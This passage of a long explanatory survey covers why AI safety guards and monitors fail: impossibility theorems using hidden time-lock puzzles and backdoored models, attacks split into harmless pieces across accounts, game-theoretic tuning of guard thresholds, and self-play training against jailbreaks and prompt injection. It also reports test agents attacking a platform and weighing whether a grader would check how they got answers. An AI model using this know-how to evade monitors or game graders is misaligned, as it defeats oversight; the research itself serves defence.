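The theorem is narrower than the description in Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), which says the work shows that jailbreaks will always exist if developers devote less computation to safety than to capability. If ε were one half and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would cover only guards that take far fewer than a million steps, so it would not cover a guard that takes a tenth as many steps as its model.

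Whether a guard can open a puzzle depends on how many steps it can run one after another. In principle, a small guard that reasons at length could therefore open a puzzle that a larger guard could not open if it had to give its verdict immediately.

The theorem also concerns a specially built model. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) point out in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture Gluch gave at MIT, that the theorem does not show that an arbitrary deployed model can be jailbroken. M′ checks every prompt for a hidden puzzle, which an honest developer has no reason to make a model do. The theorem therefore proves that bad cases exist, but not that they are common or that an attacker could easily create one for a present-day model.

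Ball and colleagues accept that their model may seem contrived, but they note that such flaws have mattered before. In 2016, attackers stole over $60 million by exploiting a flaw that had once seemed a theoretical edge case in programs on the Ethereum blockchain. Ball and colleagues also argue that someone who can't inspect a model needs a filter that works whatever the model contains. This argument is good for a regulator, or for a business that puts a guard around another company's model, but weaker for a developer that trained the model itself.

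A milder version of the problem occurs in ordinary models when users write prompts in codes that a small guard can't read. In small experiments, Ball and colleagues found that jailbreaks generally got past two open guards more often when they were encoded. Guards like Anthropic's can flag visible codes, but the prompts in the theorem look like ordinary text.

### Guards that read the reply

M′ answers the hidden request in plain language, so a guard that reads replies could still block the answer. Ball and colleagues therefore proved a separate theorem about output guards, in which the model hides a puzzle in its reply. The shortcut lets a model quickly create a puzzle that it could not solve. An output guard cannot tell such a reply from a harmless one, even if it also reads the prompt and uses more computation than the model.

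This theorem makes a different assumption about harm, namely that there is a measure of how harmful a reply turns out to be. Neither the model nor the guard can consult this measure, and computing it may take far more computation than either has. Ball and colleagues compare it to the world judging the reply. One of their examples is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain clients.

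They concede that output guards are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. "Trivial" is too strong, since the guards in use make mistakes even on plain text. But the concession means that the theorem has little bearing on a guard that looks for openly written weapons instructions. The theorem matters more if a developer expects a guard to foresee the long-term effects of a complicated plan.

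### Which ways out remain

The later conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), concludes that a filter needs about as much computation as the model uses, plus access to the model's architecture and weights. A guard with enough computation could open a time-lock puzzle, but Ball and colleagues also prove versions of the theorem in which the attacker encrypts the request with a key that matches one inside the model. No outside guard can read that request in a practical amount of time, even if the guard is more powerful than the model. A guard with access to the weights might find the key.

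A guard must meet these requirements, but nobody has proved that meeting them is enough. Marinov and Fitzgerald note that even a guard as powerful as the model it protects might fail on prompts designed to fool the guard.

Ball and colleagues argue against relying on a separate guard as powerful as the model it protects, because a developer with such a guard could use it in place of the untrusted model, and would still need someone to make sure the guard was aligned. This objection is weaker when the danger comes from users. A guard that only produces a score can't write instructions for a weapon, even if an attacker fools it, so a developer may have good reason to run both models. The main obstacle is then the cost of running them. A cascade would not help against the prompts in the theorem, because a cheap first guard that reads only the text would not flag them for the stronger guard.

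They also argue that guards that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them can fail. In their proof, the attacker puts a hidden watermark in the prompt, and the model gives a harmful answer whenever it detects the mark. Rewriting fails if the watermark survives the guard's changes. But no known watermark survives every possible edit, so the proof doesn't cover a guard that changes the prompt enough to remove it.

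A linear probe takes little compute, but it reads the activations of a model that has to solve the puzzle to answer. The theorem on prompts covers only guards outside the model, so it leaves open whether a probe that keeps reading activations during the reply would work. Such a probe might still fail, since someone who builds a malicious model might also be able to disguise its activations.

### Harmful results from permitted pieces

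An older argument against filters needs no malicious model. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, point out that a user can assemble forbidden content from permitted pieces. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays, is built from functions that can each be harmless. A user could ask for these functions in separate conversations and put them together. If e₁ to eₙ are the pieces and S is the structure that combines them, the forbidden result w is:

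w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

More computing power wouldn't help a guard that judges one exchange at a time, because each piece really is harmless by itself.

Glukhov and colleagues apply the argument to the extreme case of a system that can give only two replies, such as "yes" and "no". If the model follows instructions well enough, a user can ask for a forbidden text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a page of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 questions. An output guard could therefore rule out every leak only by allowing just one possible reply. However, the attack assumes weak checks on prompts, and an input guard could probably learn to recognise such questions.

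A more important limit is that the attacker has to know how the pieces fit together. A person can spell out a recipe with the letters of the alphabet only if they already know the recipe. The argument therefore applies best to people who have a plan but lack the skill to carry out parts of it. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* gives the example of people who seek remote jobs under false identities and ask a model for cover letters and answers to interview questions.

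### Monitoring the pieces together

Monitoring across accounts can sometimes reveal such attacks. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which attackers used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against thirty victims. The attackers split the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic discovered the misuse by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

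Brown and colleagues built a monitor that looks for attacks spread across accounts while requests are still arriving. It scores how suspicious each request is and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. When a group contains enough suspicious requests, a language model checks whether they belong to one attack by processing them together.

To test the monitor, the researchers had an open model, gpt-oss-120b, plan cyberattacks and give the pieces to GPT-5.2 agents that did not know the full goal. The planner solved none of a set of hard security exercises alone, but it solved 36.7% to 40% of them with the agents' help. An attacker may therefore need less skill than Glukhov and colleagues assumed, because a fairly weak model can plan the attack and divide it into pieces.

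An ordinary monitor that judged each agent's work separately caught only about 20% of these attacks at modest false-alarm rates. The new monitor caught attacks about 30% earlier than ordinary monitors did and added almost no delay to about 99% of traffic. It also caught standard jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same prompt across accounts. However, the simulated traffic contained only 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. The monitor's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, and a real service has far more harmless traffic than the simulation did.

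Sun and colleagues tested an adapted version of this monitor as one of ten policies, and it stopped none of the attacks. The monitor groups similar requests, and the harmless requests in the test were for the same functions as the attacker's, so it grouped innocent users with the attacker.

They also tested a monitor that was told exactly which function each request would supply. With one record for all users, it stopped every attack but blocked 22.3% of the harmless requests for the same functions. With a separate record for each account, it blocked no harmless requests, but an attacker who used a new account for every piece always succeeded. A real monitor would have much less information, since, as Pramod and colleagues note, nobody can list every harmful goal in advance.

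An attacker can also learn which kinds of requests and accounts get through. In simulations by Sun and colleagues, an attacker that stuck to one approach typically succeeded 47.2% of the time, while an attacker that learned only from whether the monitor allowed or blocked its requests reached 99.4%.

Glukhov and colleagues concluded in 2023 that developers should treat misuse as a security problem and manage it with access controls and user monitoring. In the scheme they sketch, every user, tool and file has a level of trust, and a tool carries out instructions only from someone at its own level or higher. An untrusted user whose harmful request gets past a guard still can't use the most sensitive tools.

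## Choosing a guard's strictness as a game against attackers

The earlier rule for setting a threshold weighs missed harm against false refusals, but it treats attackers' behavior as fixed. A stricter guard may lead some attackers to give up and others to change their methods. Game theory studies situations like this, in which the result of one side's choice depends on what the other side does.

### A guard with two settings

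A game has players, strategies each player can choose from, and payoffs, which are numbers for how good each outcome is for each player. Suppose the players are a chatbot provider, who can make its guard lenient or strict, and an attacker, who can attack or stay away. Under the strict setting, false refusals lower the provider's payoff by 10. Harm from an attack lowers it by 50 on average under the lenient setting and by 10 under the strict one. With these invented numbers, and some for the attacker, the payoffs are as follows.

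| | The attacker attacks | The attacker stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient guard | Provider −50, attacker 20 | Provider 0, attacker 0 |
| Strict guard | Provider −20, attacker −5 | Provider −10, attacker 0 |

A best response is the strategy that serves a player best, given what the other player does. The attacker's best response to a lenient guard is to attack, and the provider's best response to an attack is a strict guard. But the attacker's best response to a strict guard is to stay away, and then the provider would do better with a lenient one, so no pair of fixed choices is stable.

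A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In this game, both players have to randomise to reach one. The provider uses the strict setting 80% of the time, so the attacker's average gain from attacking is zero. The attacker attacks 25% of the time, so the provider loses 12.5 on average with either setting.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits first, and the other sees that choice and responds as well as possible. If the provider commits to being strict slightly more than 80% of the time, the attacker does better by staying away. The provider then loses only about 8, all from false refusals. The provider does better here because it can't go back on its choice. If it could secretly loosen the guard once attacks stopped, an attacker who expected this would keep trying.

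*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) explains that committing first never leaves the defender worse off than in a Nash equilibrium, because the defender can always commit to its Nash strategy. This assumes that an attacker with two equally good options picks the one the defender prefers. The defender can usually ensure this by adjusting its strategy slightly, as with "slightly more than 80%".

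The Stackelberg version fits a guard fairly well because a provider sets a threshold and may leave it alone for weeks, while attackers send queries and see which ones get through. Attackers don't need to know why the provider chose that threshold, but the provider needs to know what an attack is worth to them and can only estimate it.

The provider's payoff must also include false refusals. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026), a paper on attacks split across several requests, proves that in a game that counts only malicious requests, a defender that refuses everything gets the best possible score, and refusing everything is part of a Nash equilibrium.

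### When an attack stops paying

Suppose an attempt costs the attacker c, success is worth v, and a flag costs the attacker k, for example because they lose an account. If the guard catches each attempt with probability d, and every attempt it misses succeeds, the attacker's average gain per attempt is:

(1 − d) · v − d · k − c

Attacking doesn't pay if this is zero or less, which is the same as:

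d ≥ (v − c) / (v + k)

With v = 100 and c = 5, the guard must catch 95% of attempts if the attacker faces no penalty for being flagged. If each flag carries a penalty of 45, the guard only has to catch about 66%.

An attacker who keeps trying until something works needs 1/(1 − d) attempts on average, at an average total cost of (c + d · k)/(1 − d). That cost is at least v exactly when the condition above holds, so persistence doesn't make an unprofitable attack profitable, as long as d stays the same from one attempt to the next.

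The provider benefits because a guard that is allowed to miss more attacks can refuse fewer harmless requests. Suppose a guard catches 95% of attempts at one threshold and wrongly refuses 0.5% of harmless exchanges. At a looser threshold, it catches 66% and wrongly refuses 0.01%. Among 10 million harmless exchanges, the stricter threshold causes 50,000 false refusals and the looser one causes 1,000. If the attacker loses 45 when flagged, both thresholds deter the attack.

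The looser threshold is risky because v may be higher than estimated. An attacker who values success at 1,000 would gain about 305 per attempt against it, and a third of their attempts would get through. Even with the penalty of 45, a guard would have to catch about 95% of attempts to deter that attacker. Penalties for flags therefore work best against people with a modest amount to gain and do little to deter someone who badly wants a weapon.

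The penalty can also fall on the 1,000 harmless users the looser guard flags. This is another reason to act only after several flags on one account.

The required catch rate is lower if some attempts get past the guard but fail on the target model. For example, if only half of the missed attempts produce a useful answer, a missed attempt is worth 50 on average, and with a penalty of 45 the guard has to catch only about 47% of attempts.

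### What attempts and flags cost in practice

Researchers who study attacks often assume that a flagged query has no worse consequences for the attacker than any other query. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) criticises this assumption because in many real systems a flag can lead to rate limits, blocklisting or review by a person. k should account for all of these consequences.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose measuring an attacker's effort in time. Testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each answer takes. Banning the testers would interrupt their work, so the developer only tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their total. A second team finds out how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

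Attackers also differ in how much time they will spend, so a stricter guard reduces the number who carry on instead of stopping everyone at once. Clymer and colleagues describe this with a simple equation. Let Q be the number of requests an attacker would make per day if the model had no safeguards, and let E(r) be the extra time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests. The chance p that the attacker's whole project succeeds is then:

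p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers, makes 10 requests a day and spends 20 extra days getting past the safeguards. After 30 days, this attacker has the same chance of success as after 10 days with an unguarded model. An attacker who gives up after two weeks would stop before getting all 100 answers. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and experts would have to estimate how long real attackers persist.

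### When the attacker learns

The deterrence condition treats d as fixed, but an attacker can learn from failed attempts and find prompts that the guard rarely catches. The attacker does this long search once and may use the result many times. If the search costs S and the method it produces works n times before the provider repairs the guard, the attack is worthwhile whenever n · v exceeds S, ignoring the small cost of using the method.

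The UK AI Security Institute's automated attack on Anthropic's guard cost $330, using accounts exempt from bans. If the guard had flagged 1% of the attack's 660,000 queries and each flag had cost the attacker a dollar, the search would have cost another $6,600. A small penalty per flag can therefore make a long search much more expensive, even if it hardly affects someone who needs only a few attempts.

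Attackers can also share what they learn. Clymer and colleagues point out that many more people look for jailbreaks after a model's release, and that someone with no harmful plans may publish one that others misuse. In one of their simulations, risk crossed the acceptable limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared. It took that long because a novice's project is slow even with the model's full help, and the delay gives the developer time to respond.

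An attacker is deterred by the perceived chance of getting caught, which may differ from the true chance. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (Graber, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents instead of human attackers. In July 2026, 684 agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents could already produce correct answers to their tasks, but they treated it as a risk that the grader would check how they had obtained them.

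In Graber's model, no agent attacks unless its confidence that the grader makes this check is greater than:

η / (η + B)

Here η is the danger the agents see in attacking, and B measures how far they could alter the record that the grader examines, acting alone and together. If B is 3 and η is 1, agents attack only if they are more than 25% confident that the grader checks. If η drops to 0.1, the threshold falls to about 3%. Graber proves this threshold for the model but bases the model on a single incident, so it is unclear how well the model describes other incidents. For a guard, the same reasoning suggests that bans deter few people if attackers rarely hear of them.

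A provider can also make failed attempts less informative to attackers. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026) analyses a defender that gives the attacker a made-up answer instead of a refusal. The attacker can't easily tell this answer from an ordinary mistake by the model, and the paper proves that the attacker does no better at equilibrium than in the original game. But a harmless user who triggers a false alarm would get false information without warning, which could be much worse than a refusal.

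### Randomised thresholds

An attacker who has learned a fixed threshold can choose the most rewarding request that scores just below it. If the provider lowers the threshold, the attacker can switch to a request that scores just below the new one. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) shows that the defender generally has to randomise the threshold.

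Dritsoula and colleagues study a game in which a user is an attacker with probability p and an ordinary user otherwise. The attacker chooses how aggressively to act, and more aggressive attacks bring a higher reward r. The attacker loses a fixed amount c_d if detected, and the defender loses c_fa each time it flags an ordinary user. They prove that the defender does just as well using only threshold rules, which flag everything worth more than a certain amount to the attacker. The defender should choose among several of these thresholds at random.

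The probabilities follow from making the attacker indifferent. Suppose detection costs the attacker 10 and the available attacks earn 2, 4, 6 and 8. If the defender detects them 0%, 20%, 40% and 60% of the time, each one earns 2 on average and the attacker gains nothing by becoming more aggressive. To achieve this, the defender sets its threshold at 4, 6 or 8, each with a probability of 20%, and flags nothing the rest of the time. In general, the probability of using the threshold r_i, except at the ends of the range, is:

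(r_i − r_(i−1)) / c_d

The attacker in turn imitates ordinary users. If P(r) is the share of ordinary users whose behaviour looks like an attack with reward r, the attacker chooses that attack with probability:

((1 − p) / p) · (c_fa / c_d) · P(r)

At this rate, the defender gains as much from catching attackers as it loses from false alarms when it flags the behaviour. The formula again applies only in the range where both sides randomise. In the paper's main example, a fifth of users are attackers, the penalty for a false alarm is 140 and the penalty for detection is 120. Within the range, attackers choose each behaviour about 4.7 times as often as ordinary users do.

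When false alarms do more harm, the defender puts more probability on higher thresholds. Attackers can then use more aggressive attacks and gain more. Rerouting flagged requests to a weaker model makes false alarms less harmful, so it could also reduce what attackers gain.

Giving the defender more information also helps, but attackers can adapt to it. In an example based on network intrusions, a second signal considerably improved the defender's payoff while the attacker was unaware of it, but most of the benefit disappeared once the attacker learned of the signal and adapted.

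Dritsoula and colleagues assume that the attacker keeps the reward even if the defender detects the attack, so their formulas don't carry over directly to a guard that blocks harmful replies. They note that this assumption rules out a spam filter that stops a message before anyone reads it. It does fit a monitor that bans an account after the user has already received some answers. Randomising can help even without the assumption, since the provider with two settings also gained by choosing between them at random.

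Randomising can backfire if each query gets a new random threshold. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, consider an attacker who simply sends the same input again and again. If a random classifier catches it with probability p each time, it catches all N attempts with probability:

p^N

If a random guard catches a particular prompt 80% of the time, an attacker who sends the prompt ten times has an 89% chance of getting it through at least once. A fixed guard gives the same verdict every time, so repeating the prompt achieves nothing. In tests on an image classifier, Lucas and colleagues found that the random version of a defence became less accurate with repeated attempts, while the fixed version did not.

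They assume that queries are cheap and carry little risk. If every flag costs 45, the attacker with the 80% prompt is flagged four times on average before succeeding and loses money. A provider could also draw a threshold once per account or per week instead of once per query, although an attacker with many accounts would still get many draws.

### Spreading limited inspection over many targets

A provider may have too few reviewers to examine every suspicious conversation. Airports and ports have a similar shortage of security staff, which researchers have long modeled as a Stackelberg security game. The defender commits to a probability of inspecting each target, and the attacker, who knows these probabilities but not the day's schedule, picks a target. Los Angeles International Airport has used such a model to place checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US Federal Air Marshals Service has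 used one to assign marshals to flights.

Suppose a provider's reviewers can inspect conversations on only one subject each day, either biology or cybersecurity. A successful attack is worth 10 to the attacker in biology and 5 in cybersecurity, and an attack on the subject under inspection earns nothing. If the reviewers split their days equally, the attacker chooses biology and expects to gain 5. If they spend two thirds of their days on biology, the attacker expects to gain about 3.3 from either subject. Any other split would let the attacker expect more than 3.3 from one of the subjects.

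The provider may not know whether attackers have studied its inspections. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that in many security games this makes no difference to the defender's choice, because the best strategy to commit to is also a Nash equilibrium strategy. Their proof requires that an inspector who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group. Air marshals don't meet this condition because they have to fly complete round trips. The result also failed in a relatively large number of simulated games in which the attacker could hit several targets at once, as people who misuse chatbots usually can.

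Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, propose using security games for AI. A developer could use them to decide which human feedback to check for deliberate corruption before training on it, or how to divide reviewers among subjects such as medicine and coding when testing a model. It could also use them to assign models of different cost and reliability to different tasks, assuming that attacks will occur where protection is weakest.

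The paper reports no experiments testing the proposal. A chatbot's tasks are open-ended, unlike an airport's fixed list of terminals, and an attacker may combine several tasks. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that the payoffs are hard to estimate and may change quickly. A developer who underestimates how much attackers value a subject will inspect it too little.

### Preventing flaws or repairing them quickly

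Besides adjusting a guard or its inspections, a provider can spend money on finding flaws before attackers do or on repairing them sooner after an attack succeeds. Majumdar and Chavan (2026) study how a defender should split its budget between the two in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*.

They model a race to find one flaw. The defender finds and removes it at rate m. An attacker who puts in effort a finds it at rate r · a and therefore gets there first with probability ra/(ra + m). After a successful attack, the defender makes repairs at rate μ, so the attacker's access lasts 1/μ on average. If the attacker earns b per day of access and pays s per unit of effort, their expected gain is:

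(b / μ) · ra / (ra + m) − s · a

The first small amount of effort is the most productive. It succeeds with a probability of about ra/m, so it earns about b · r · a/(m · μ) and costs s · a. If even this doesn't pay, no amount of effort does. The defender therefore deters the attacker if:

m · μ ≥ b · r / s

With the paper's illustrative values of b = 4, r = 1 and s = 1, the product of the two rates must be at least 4. A defender that starts with both rates at 1 can reach this by doubling both or quadrupling one. Faster repair deters attackers because it makes a successful attack less valuable.

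The table shows the results at several equilibria, which differ in how much it costs the defender to improve each rate.

| What the defender pays to improve | Chance of a successful attack | Expected time under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0.50 |
| Discovery only | 33% | 0.33 |
| Repair only | 36% | 0.22 |
| Both, with some attacks continuing | 33% | 0.20 |
| Enough to deter | 0% | 0 |

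Repair happens only after an attack has succeeded, but investing in it still makes a successful attack less likely, because attackers search less when any access they gain won't last. When defenders get better at discovering flaws, attackers may initially work harder to find them first, but the chance of a successful attack never rises.

The cheapest way to deter attackers depends on what discovery and repair each cost. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's examples, an extra unit of discovery costs 0.6 and one of repair costs 1.2, and deterrence requires the product of the discovery and repair rates to reach about 6.7. Improving discovery alone achieves this at a cost of 3.40, while the cheapest combination of the two costs 2.58.

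Deterrence may still cost more than the attacks it prevents. Let κ and η now be the cost of raising discovery and repair by one unit, L the defender's loss per day of access, m₀ its existing discovery rate, and θ the product needed for deterrence. If the existing rates don't already deter, full deterrence minimises the defender's total cost exactly when:

κ ≤ L / (2θ) or η ≤ L · m₀² / (2θ²)

With L = 8, θ = 4 and m₀ = 1, the defender should spend enough to deter attacks if a unit of discovery costs 1 or less, or a unit of repair costs 0.25 or less. If discovery costs at least 2 and repair at least 6, the defender does best to spend nothing extra and accept the attacks. Between these ranges, it should improve its discovery rate, its repair rate or both, and still accept some attacks.

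Majumdar and Chavan prove these conditions for their model, but they use illustrative prices and rates that are not fitted to data from real attacks. The model also assumes that harm grows the longer the attacker has access. That may suit a jailbreak that someone uses every day to write malware, but it suits weapons instructions much less well, because a repair can't take back an answer the attacker has already saved.

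### Whether repairs add up

The race covers only one flaw. For many flaws, Majumdar and Chavan prove a separate theorem about repeated testing. Suppose there are N possible attacks, and each round of testing finds any attack that still works with a probability of at least ε. If every discovery leads to a working repair and later updates never undo it, the defender eventually blocks all N attacks. The chance that any remain after t rounds is at most:

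N · (1 − ε)^t

If there are 1,000 possible attacks and the defender has a 1% chance of finding each one per round, about 990 rounds are enough to block them all with 95% probability. A repair that blocks a family of similar attacks reduces the number of rounds needed. If new attacks keep becoming possible, for instance because conversations get longer, the defender can eventually block each particular attack and still have others unblocked at any given time.

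These assumptions are hard to meet. A retrained guard may block the reported prompts but miss new versions, as happened when Lee and colleagues adapted their attack to an improved detector. Retraining can also weaken protection that worked before. Majumdar and Chavan therefore recommend testing every update against all earlier attacks and on a set of harmless prompts that the guard must still allow.

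The harmless prompts matter because the investment game does not penalize false refusals. A provider could remove a flaw by blocking an entire subject, and this would count as a perfect repair in the game.

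## Training attackers and defenders against each other

The games in the previous section are small enough to solve by hand, but a conversation with a language model is not. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 prompts of only 20 tokens, and a complete strategy for the defender must include a reply to each.

In self-play, an attacker model learns to beat the current defender model, the defender learns to resist the attacker's new prompts, and the process repeats. The hope is that the two approach a Nash equilibrium of such a game.

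They may never reach it. In the earlier example of a provider with two settings, players who always switched to their best response would cycle through the same choices forever.

Most work of this kind trains the target model itself to refuse better rather than producing a separate guard. A guard model may still serve as the judge of which side won.

### One model playing both sides

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a single language model as both attacker and defender. The model rewrites a request as the attacker, then answers the rewritten version as the defender. It reasons before writing in each role, but only the finished text passes to the other role. The guard model WildGuard then labels the exchange, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights to make each role more successful.

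In the idealised version of the game, a judge gives each prompt x and reply y a score r(x, y) between −1 and 1. An unsafe reply scores −1, and a safe one scores 0 or more, depending on how helpful it is. With π_A and π_D as the strategies of the attacker and the defender, the objective is:

min over π_A, max over π_D: E[r(x, y)], where x comes from π_A and y from π_D(x)

E is the average score over the prompts and replies that the strategies produce. The game is zero-sum because whatever one player gains, the other loses.

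### Why no prompt works at equilibrium

Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium of this game, the defender gives a safe reply to every possible prompt. The proof relies on the fact that the defender can always refuse, which scores 0:

1. A defender that refused everything would score 0 against any attacker. At equilibrium the defender can't gain by changing its strategy, so its average score, V, must already be at least 0.
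2. Suppose there were a prompt that drew an unsafe reply. An attacker that sent only this prompt would push the average score down to −1.
3. Since −1 is less than V, the attacker would gain by switching to this prompt. The two strategies would then not be an equilibrium, so no such prompt can exist.

Unlike any test, the conclusion covers prompts that nobody has tried. But "safe" here means that the judge scores the reply as safe. If the judge overlooks some kind of harm, a defender at equilibrium may still cause it. The theorem also describes only the equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee training will reach it.

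### Refusing everything is also an equilibrium

A defender that refuses every prompt is perfectly safe but useless, and it also satisfies the theorem. Suppose one request is so harmful that refusal is the best possible reply. If the attacker sends only that request and the defender refuses everything, the score is 0. The attacker can't lower it, because every prompt gets a refusal, and the defender can't raise it, because refusal is already the best reply to that request.

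Liu and colleagues avoid this outcome by changing what earns the attacker a reward. Half of the original requests are harmless, and the attacker tries to reword these to look suspicious, scoring if the defender refuses one. A separate reward encourages the attacker to keep the original intent, since otherwise it could score by making a harmless request harmful, which the defender would be right to refuse.

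These rewards prevented most unnecessary refusals, but the models' answers still got worse. In a test of general helpfulness, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 won 37% of comparisons with GPT-4o before self-play and 21% afterwards. The researchers therefore mixed in ordinary training on 30,000 prompts that the original model had answered. This restored the win rate to 38%, but it also raised the success rate of one set of disguised harmful prompts from 27.2% to 37.2%.

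The game in the theorem does not include the extra rewards. Liu and colleagues interpret them as limits on the players' strategies, such as a rule that the defender must not refuse harmless requests. Training only penalises violations of these limits rather than preventing them, so the theorem applies to it approximately at best.

### How close the training came

Before this training, the disguised prompts succeeded against the same Qwen model 74.2% of the time, so self-play cut their success rate by half. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 67.5% to 21.4%. Neither result is an equilibrium, because the rate would then be zero.

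Liu and colleagues also tested three attack methods not used in training. Against the Qwen model, an attacker that revises single prompts succeeded 21.8% of the time before self-play and 10.8% after. The success rate of a search that combines and mutates prompts fell from 17% to 10.5%. An attacker that plans conversations over several turns still succeeded on 33 of 50 harmful tasks, down from 38. Self-play used only single prompts, which may explain why it helped less against conversations.

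Training against an opponent that also learns seems to help both sides. An attacker trained against a fixed defender ended up using the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%. A defender trained on fixed prompts failed on 50.5% of the disguised prompts, compared with 37.2% for one trained through self-play, with the same ordinary training mixed in for both. On another collection of jailbreaks, though, the two defenders performed almost equally.

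### An equilibrium at every prompt

In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) use separate models for the attacker and the defender. They argue that one set of weights can't easily learn two opposite goals, because an update that improves the attacker may undo what the defender has learned. Their method freezes the attacker while the defender trains, then freezes the defender while the attacker trains.

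An ordinary chat model makes a poor attacker because it often refuses to rewrite harmful requests. The researchers therefore first trained the attacker on examples of 20 rewriting styles, along with reasoning that another model had written to explain each rewrite.

They also use a stricter kind of equilibrium, called a subgame-perfect equilibrium. It requires the defender to have the best possible reply to every prompt, whereas a Nash equilibrium requires this only for the prompts the attacker actually sends. A subgame here is the part of the game that remains once a particular prompt has arrived.

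The difference between Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria matters if the defender's replies vary. Suppose that for some prompt the defender gives a helpful answer that scores 0.5 in 99% of cases and a harmful one that scores −1 in the rest. Its average is 0.485, so an attacker with another prompt that averages 0 has no reason to send this one. The defender then loses nothing by sometimes giving the harmful answer. This behavior can persist at a Nash equilibrium but not at a subgame-perfect one, because dropping the harmful answer would improve the defender's reply to that prompt.

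The safety theorem of Wen and colleagues follows almost immediately. For any prompt, an optimal defender gives only replies with the highest available score. Refusal is always available and scores at least 0, so none of the defender's replies can score below 0. Refusing everything is no longer an equilibrium, as long as the judge scores a helpful answer to a harmless question above a refusal. But this stronger result depends on a stronger assumption, because the definition requires the defender to respond optimally to every possible prompt, and training covers only a tiny fraction of them.

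### What MAGIC achieved

On one set of jailbreaks, MAGIC reduced the attack success rate against Qwen2.5-7B from 36.5% to 2.3%. Qwen3Guard, the guard model that judged this test, had also supplied the rewards during training. Wen and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge when they tested attack methods the defender had not trained against. The table gives the share of harmful requests on which each method succeeded against three versions of Qwen2.5-7B.

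| Attack | Original model | Self-play with one model | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, the request in plain words | 25.6% | 19.4% | 13.4% |
| Search that uses the model's weights | 43.9% | 22.5% | 11.3% |
| Repeated rewriting | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% |
| Rewriting along several branches | 63.8% | 40.0% | 35.6% |
| Combining and mutating prompts | 47.8% | 30.3% | 24.4% |
| A newer version of the same | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% |

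MAGIC did best in every row, but the strongest attack, which runs over several turns, still succeeded on 85.4% of requests, compared with 94.9% against the original model.

The choice of judge made a large difference to the trained models' results. With Qwen3Guard as judge, the original model failed on 25% of the plainly worded requests from the same benchmark, almost the same as with GPT-4o. The model trained with MAGIC failed on 1.9% with Qwen3Guard as judge and 13.4% with GPT-4o. The two tests may have differed in other ways, but self-play with one model, which had used WildGuard as its judge in training, showed a similar gap, at 4.7% and 19.4%. Training against one guard model may therefore teach the target model to give harmful answers that other guards also miss. If so, a guard placed around that model would add less protection than the guard's own test results suggest.

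Whether an adapting attacker makes the model safer is also less clear here than in the work of Liu and colleagues. When Wen and colleagues kept their attacker frozen throughout, the resulting defender failed on 12.7% of disguised harmful prompts, compared with 19.8% for the full method, MAGIC. But the defender trained against the frozen attacker answered only 81.2% of a set of harmless questions with alarming wording, compared with 94.5% for MAGIC. The adapting attacker seems mainly to have kept the defender from refusing too much. The findings may differ partly because this frozen attacker was already skilled, whereas Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training on a fixed set of prompts.

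MAGIC did not avoid false refusals entirely. The larger Qwen2.5-14B answered 93.6% of the same harmless questions before training and 88.8% after it.

### One attacker against many defenders

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) applied self-play at a much larger scale in *GPT-Red*. They trained an attacker with about as much computation as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a recent flagship model. GPT-Red deals mainly with prompt injections against AI agents.

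In each training round, the attacker may change one piece of what the defending agent will read, such as an email or a search result. The attacker can test drafts on the agent and revise them before submitting a final version. It earns a reward if the agent carries out the instruction hidden in that text. The agent earns a reward if it ignores the instruction and finishes the user's task, so an agent that stopped working would earn none.

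In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow kind of attack. The researchers then trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses, which encouraged it to find each one's vulnerabilities. In an experiment with nine defenders, attacks that beat one often failed against others.

This also makes the training more like the situation of a developer who doesn't know which attacker will come. An equilibrium between two particular models is little evidence of how either would perform against a third. In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained some defenders against a learning attacker and others against frozen ones. Those trained against the learning attacker improved faster and ended up more robust to attacks they had not seen.

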